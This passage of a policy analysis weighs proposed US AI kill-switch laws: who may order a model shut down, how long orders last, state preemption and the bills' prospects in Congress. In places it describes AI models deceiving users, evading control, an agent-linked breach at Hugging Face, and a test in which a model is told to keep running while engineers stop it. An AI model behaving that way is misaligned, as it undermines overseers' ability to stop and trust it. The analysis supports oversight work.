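Narrower orders would help too. Lieu's bill would let the Secretary order a company to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. The FRONTIER Act more explicitly allows orders that apply to particular people, purposes or channels of access, or that depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. Commerce could, for example, cut off the public and leave hospitals connected. That would work if the danger came from malicious users, but not if the model had begun to deceive its users, because the hospitals would then be relying on a system nobody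 could trust.

In that case, they would need a substitute. Developers replace their models every few months, so an older version will often exist. A hospital that had tested it in advance could switch back to it.

### Five answers to who should decide

Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that California's and New York's frontier AI laws define serious incidents but give nobody the authority to interrupt a model. Perez also analyzed 1,213 AI incidents selected from a larger set. Financial Express reported that about 80% of them had no usable way to stop the system, and that in four out of five of those cases the missing element was legal, not technical. That comes to nearly 800 incidents, though the count depends on what Perez considers a usable stop. The finding suggests that settling who may give the order matters at least as much as the engineering.

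Kennedy's bill would leave the decision to the company, Lieu's would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act would give it to the Secretary of Commerce. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on October 16, would have a federal judge decide. Also in October, Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposed that AI companies operate under federal charters, with inspectors who could order a shutdown.

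| Who decides | Trigger | Speed | Check on abuse | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Its own judgment | Minutes to hours | None from outside | Knows the system best |
| Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | No fixed time, but must consult two officials | Reconsideration and appeal while the order stands | Network defense, through CISA |
| Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Immediate, if there is no time for notice | Expiry dates, a hearing, then a court | A new under secretary for AI security and licensed outside assessors |
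| Federal judge | Foreseeable and imminent risk of similar size | Depends on the court | The government must make its case first | A generalist judge, with evidence from Commerce |
| Federal inspectors | None reported | By direct order | None reported | A new authority with its own testing facilities |

A company can act fastest and knows its system best, but it loses revenue when the system stops. A rule that leaves the decision entirely to the company works only if its managers are willing to accept that loss.

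#### Commerce and the FRONTIER Act

Lieu's bill would apply after an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act on a present or impending risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to help someone with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

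The power would cover models in development and internal use, with no general exclusion for tests. Officials could therefore have used it on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, but only if they had found that a far larger disaster was close. Lieu's trigger would allow action over less serious events, but only after they had happened.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without notice if the danger left no time for it. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order could then replace it for 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order only on a new finding.

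Under the FRONTIER Act, every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. Lieu's draft has no such time limits or conditions, and copying these parts of the Act would improve it. Defying an order from Commerce could cost $10 million a day, half the maximum in Lieu's draft, but anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

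The weakness is in the first 45 days. Except on certain constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. A provisional order as short as the June cutoff, which lasted 19 days, would end before a judge could consider whether the evidence supported it.

The two House bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize this unless it expressly referred to that section of the Act, and Lieu's draft does not. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security could still make companies maintain shutdown controls, and perhaps give orders over lesser incidents, but it probably could not order a shutdown in the most serious cases. The sponsors would have to decide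 which department was in charge.

Commerce seems better placed to judge whether a model is dangerous, because the FRONTIER Act would give it specialist staff and reports from licensed assessors. CISA knows more about stopping an intrusion already under way. On November 19, Trahan outlined revisions that would add an earlier step, a power to order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A week later she had not released the text.

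#### A judge, in Anthropic's draft

Two days before Commerce cut off its models in June, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. Its October draft bill would require Commerce to petition the federal district court in Washington to use that authority, and would bar every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion match the FRONTIER Act's.

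Requiring a court order gives a company the best protection against a hostile administration, but it is also the hardest option to use in an emergency. Judges can grant temporary restraining orders within hours, but the government would have to persuade one with technical evidence that came largely from the company.

That evidence might be weak, too. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer objected that outside evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. CNA reported that Bullock still called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the proposal made him "viscerally angry".

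Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state law. The draft would do more for safety if it let Commerce act first and go to court afterward.

Under both the draft and the FRONTIER Act, outside assessors who found an imminent danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, which is a long time when a catastrophe may be close. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) presents this referral as the first step toward an emergency order.

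#### Inspectors, in Jayapal's charter plan

Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is a framework, not yet a bill. It would require companies to maintain shutdown controls that federal safety inspectors "could trigger by direct order", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Common Dreams reported in *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* that her office described "round-the-clock federal oversight" and "a government-controlled kill switch".

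Constant oversight would address the delay in the other designs, because the government would not have to wait for a company to report. But neither account mentions a threshold for shutting a system down or a way to appeal. The Clipper Chip comparison fits Lieu's bill loosely, but it would fit a government-controlled switch much better. An intruder who took over the inspectors' controls might be able to shut down several companies at once.

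A combination would probably work better than any of the five alone. Companies would have to act immediately, and a department could order a shutdown if they did not. The order would lapse within about a week unless a judge extended it, so officials could respond to an emergency without having six weeks of unreviewed power over a company's main product.

### A president and a disfavored company

Recent events support the worry that a president could use a shutdown power to punish a company. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the White House considered an executive order to remove the company's products from government systems entirely, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Relations improved after agencies began testing Anthropic's Mythos model.

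U.S. District Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against the government. She wrote that the law did not support the "Orwellian notion" of branding a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, as another issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. By September a court had struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). But a company can more easily survive losing some government contracts during a lawsuit than losing its main product.

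Both cabinet secretaries would answer to the president, and both bills leave room for an administration to order a shutdown on a pretext. Lieu's definition of a loss of control is so broad that a hostile administration could probably find an incident at almost any developer and choose which ones to pursue. The order would have to be proportionate, which would limit it, but the company would have to obey while it contested the order.

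The FRONTIER Act has a higher threshold and requires written reasons for a final order. But its exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the law and to the Secretary's authority. A company that accepted the law but said officials were using it to retaliate might have to wait for the final order before bringing its claim. The clause that binds the president applies only to action taken on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so an official who gave another reason, such as the security of the Pentagon's supply chain, could avoid it.

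Supporters of a shutdown law can reply that companies already face pressure from the White House, with fewer protections. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, it was worried about the model's hacking abilities and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

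Hashim, who wrote the article, accepted that private companies should not decide alone who gets such a model. But he objected that the White House had no specific authority to block it and no concrete thresholds for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but its relationship with the administration was already poor, and refusing might have made it worse. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

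The reply is partly persuasive. A company that receives a request has no order to appeal, no written reasons to dispute and no expiry date. A new law would not stop officials from making requests, though. The FRONTIER Act would make unauthorized restrictions unenforceable, but the Mythos request was never enforceable. One reason for that request, the shortage of computing power, was also unrelated to catastrophic risk.

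A good statute would mainly help a company refuse a White House request to shut down a system. The company's lawyers could tell the White House to make the required finding and issue an order, or drop the matter. Lieu's bill would offer less of this protection, since it is not written as the only route to a shutdown.

### How to find out whether a switch works

Under Lieu's draft, Homeland Security would have to verify a shutdown only after a company said it had carried out an order, so a fault in the shutdown mechanism might not be discovered until it was needed. California may require more. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered experts to recommend emergency shutdown mechanisms for frontier models, with ongoing independent checks of their effectiveness, Financial Express reported. About two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required kill switches. Jason Goldman,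 one of the four experts he named, has asked who verifies that a company can shut its model down.

Regular drills would answer much of that question. Stopping a popular model for practice would annoy customers, but developers often retire old models and could run a full drill on the day they withdraw one. Inspectors would time how long it took from the order's arrival until every server, including those at cloud partners, refused requests, then check whether any copy had restarted and whether the agents' passwords and access keys still worked. Only two days passed between the first working credentials and high-level access at Hugging Face, so a company that took a day to stop everything would have little margin.

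Some drills should come without warning and include a forged order, to test whether staff authenticate it before they act. Others should involve customers. A hospital, for example, could disconnect its model for an hour and record which tasks failed and how long staff took to switch to a backup. Regulators would learn more about the disruption a shutdown would cause from a few such exercises than from general warnings.

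In a harder test, the testers would instruct a capable model in a sealed environment to keep running while engineers tried to stop it. The testers should publish how often the shutdown failed and how long it took, but keep the methods confidential so nobody could copy them.

Inspectors should also check whether anyone else could stop a system if its developer could not or would not. Perez argues that emergency authority has to exist at the infrastructure level and should not depend entirely on the AI company. Some of the equipment for this is starting to appear. According to IT Brew, on September 28 Nvidia launched Sentry, a hardware-level protection meant to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries. A drill could ask a cloud provider to cut off a model using only the provider's own controls, without help from the developer's staff.

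## Can shutdown legislation pass?

H.R. 9917 has made little progress since Lieu and Moran introduced it on July 23. Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. There is no sign of a hearing on the bill or of a Senate companion. The committee heard from Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, on November 18, but it is unclear whether anyone asked him about the power the bill would give him.

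On October 23, U.S. House records listed 12 cosponsors: ten Democrats and two Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. Guthrie was not among them. Luna joined on September 15, three days after Amodei's essay. Eight Democrats signed on in the first five days of October, before Guthrie and Lieu spoke. Only one more member, New Hampshire Democrat Chris Pappas, signed on in the two weeks after their remarks.

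The number of cosponsors may have grown since, and many members vote for bills they never cosponsor. But two Republicans are few for a bill that needs a Republican Speaker to schedule a vote on it this year.

Other bipartisan AI bills have stalled too. Lieu and Obernolte introduced a package of more than 20 earlier proposals in April, but it has not yet had a markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Bills that clear committee can also stall. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

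### What Guthrie can do for it

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee and to the Science Committee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. As chairman, Guthrie can hold a hearing on the bill and put it to a committee vote. He could also try to add a duty to maintain shutdown controls, which would complement the power the act already gives the Secretary of Commerce to suspend models. Or he could write a short bill that gave Commerce responsibility for both shutdown controls and suspensions.

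Guthrie cannot schedule a vote on Lieu's bill because it amends the Homeland Security Act and falls under another chairman's committee. He could cosponsor it, lobby that chairman, or ask Speaker Johnson to send it straight to the floor. Johnson matters more than either chairman in the lame-duck session, and he said on September 13 that Congress can't rush AI legislation, WLRN reported.

The FRONTIER Act is also running out of time. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a December floor vote on a combined package, according to Saxena. But by December 1, according to Politico reporting that Lau and colleagues summarized, Trahan was still rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Guthrie said in October that any bill would need support from both parties, so he would have little reason to act on a rewrite that the bill's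 Republican co-author didn't support.

### What the election changed

Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Guthrie will lose his chairmanship in January, and Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker.

House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, by acclamation on November 18. He will help set the majority's agenda but will not control any committee's calendar. Moran is now one of three co-chairs of an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI legislation. The caucus already has more than two dozen members, at least twice as many as had cosponsored the kill switch bill by late October.

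Voters gave Congress a reason to act on AI, though not specifically to pass this bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This is probably the NBC exit poll for which Lau and colleagues report a figure of more than half.

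However, the question combined two subjects, so voters afraid of rogue agents would have given the same answer as voters worried about electricity bills or local land use. The second group may be large, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI drew a bolder conclusion from the result, telling Giella that voters had rejected "Big Tech". He named the AI Kill Switch Act among the bills he hopes Democrats will now advance.

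Crowell & Moring lists many other AI proposals, covering data centers, displaced workers, liability for hacking by AI agents, and models that improve themselves. The Associated Press reported on December 4 (via CityNews) that a kill switch was among the leading ideas, but that there was no clear consensus on which of them could make it into a final law.

Committees may also compete for control of AI legislation. In October Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel on AI, and in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Lieu's bill could become part of that dispute because it would put Homeland Security in charge of emergencies that the FRONTIER Act assigns to Commerce.

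### The dispute over state law

The main obstacle to a larger package is preemption of state law. In December 2025, Lieu said that federal rules could replace state ones if Congress first set a "reasonable standard", but that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). On November 9, he told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

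Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt, the Great American AI Act, ran into this dispute. Their June draft would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Lieu co-chairs that commission, as Roll Call reported in July. Later in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze.

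The two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption of state law before introducing it. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the preemption targets the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI.

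This satisfied some critics. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, now backs the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to overriding state safeguards and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

On November 19 Trahan moved much closer to Lieu. Her outline of a revised bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and leave more protective ones in place. She has not released the text, and the wording will matter because a state law could be stricter than the federal one in one respect and weaker in another. For example, a state might require companies to report incidents within three days, but only those that killed someone, while the federal law allowed 15 days but covered many more incidents. Broadband Breakfast's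 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which law counts as "more protective".

A floor also takes away much of what the industry wanted from a federal law, because developers would have to meet the federal rules and could still face stricter ones in any state. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said on December 1 that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The original FRONTIER Act offered companies uniform rules in exchange for audits and reports. Trahan's revision keeps those requirements but drops most of the uniformity, which may be why Obernolte has not signed on.

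CCIA's economist estimated in 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure is a poor guide because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Republicans are divided on preemption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and House leaders then failed to get one into the annual defense bill. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia wrote a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the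 bill, which died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary, 69.5% to 30.5%.

### Whether a narrow shutdown bill avoids the dispute

On paper, Lieu's bill largely leaves states free to regulate frontier AI. They could keep their existing laws and pass their own kill switch requirements, because the U.S. House draft overrides only state open-records laws.

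Oregon's September order, which directs the state to consider a kill switch for certain AI systems it buys, would therefore remain in effect. It would probably also remain in effect under the original FRONTIER Act, because that bill exempts state procurement rules. Even companies that want a single national rule have less reason to object when a state sets terms as a customer.

Some conflicts would remain. If a state required AI vendors to give hospitals a week's notice before cutting them off, a company could not obey both that law and a federal emergency order to shut down immediately. The federal order would normally prevail, but this would intrude on state authority much less than barring states from regulating a whole subject.

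A bill that doesn't address state law is politically difficult because it offers nothing to members who want a single set of national rules. A kill switch is popular, so those members may prefer to save it for a package that includes preemption, or try to amend the bill. The bill avoids the dispute only if it moves on its own, but late in a session Congress often passes smaller measures by attaching them to larger ones.

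### Passing it before January 3

Lieu called the bill a "common sense idea" on November 9 and said Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session. Congress can pass contested legislation in that time. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up permits for data centers and energy projects on federal land, was introduced only in September. The Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 20, and the House began debating it on December 1, according to Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026).

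But that bill had two Republican and two Democratic authors in the Senate, and leaders gave it floor time. Lieu's bill has neither advantage. The table compares what it would need to pass this year and next.

| Step | Before January 3 | In the new Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | The Republican chairman acts, or Johnson bypasses the committee | Lieu reintroduces the bill and a Democratic chair takes it up |
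| House | A majority, or two-thirds under a fast-track procedure | A majority, which Democrats have on their own |
| Senate | Usually 60 votes, or no objection from any senator | Usually 60 votes, so at least four Republicans |
| President | A signature, or ten days without a veto while Congress is in session | A signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto |

The House can fast-track a bill under suspension of the rules, which skips the committee vote and allows only a short debate. This suits a 15-page bill, but Johnson would have to agree to it. The Senate can also fast-track a bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul has already objected to passing Kennedy's kill switch bill that way. Without unanimous consent, leaders would have to use scarce floor time to find 60 votes.

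Trump could also block the bill by leaving it unsigned if it reaches him late in the session. Under the Constitution, a bill becomes law if the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. If Congress adjourns first, an unsigned bill dies, and Congress cannot override the president. To avoid this "pocket veto", the bill would have to reach Trump by about December 22.

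Attaching Lieu's bill to the annual defense bill would solve several of these problems, because Congress treats the defense bill as must-pass. This year, though, lawmakers are using it to restrict exports of AI chips, which Johnson and Jeffries both support. Lau and colleagues name four bills whose language might go into the defense bill, and Lieu's is not among them. Crowell & Moring also mention chip exports as the AI measure that might move in the lame-duck session.

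The defense bill is not a reliable way to pass other legislation, even with leaders' support. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in November 2025 that the House was looking at using it to pass the moratorium on state AI laws (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*), but that attempt failed.

The bill therefore looks unlikely to pass before January 3. The clearest sign that its chances had improved would be Johnson scheduling it for a fast-track vote. A serious new incident could also change the timetable quickly.

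Lieu was due to discuss the next Congress at a Broadband Breakfast conference on December 1. Keith's report for the outlet the next day covered a panel on state law and did not quote Lieu. None of the three panelists, including Schruers, predicted a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Their doubts apply less to a short bill that does not change state law.

### Starting again in the new Congress

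If the bill does not pass by January 3, it expires, and Lieu will have to reintroduce it and collect new cosponsors. But he would have a friendlier House, where Democrats could pass it without Republican votes if their committees agree on which department should be in charge.

Passing the bill would be harder in the Senate. Even if all 56 members of the Democratic majority voted for it, it would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Kennedy is an obvious candidate, but his own bill leaves the company in control of the switch, so he might not accept giving the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown. Dropping that power could win over Republicans who want only the technical requirement, but it would also remove the part of Lieu's bill that deals with a company unwilling to shut its system down.

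President Trump could also veto a bill. According to Giella, he said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, refusing to approve Democratic-led legislation. A united Democratic Party would need the votes of about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Even the permitting bill received only 62 of the 95 votes cast in the Senate, just short of the two-thirds needed for an override.

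The veto threat gives Lieu a reason to keep trying this month, because a bill passed now would come from a Republican Congress and Trump's pledge would not obviously apply to it. Trump may also accept a kill switch despite the threat, since he said in April that there "should be" one for AI. McQue (2026) reports in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Bernie Sanders, who wants far stricter laws than Lieu does, thinks Trump may still be persuadable on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day".

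Trump might also like that Lieu's bill would give the emergency power to a member of his cabinet. That provision could make the bill less appealing to Democrats who watched the administration punish Anthropic earlier this year, although ten Democrats had cosponsored it by October.
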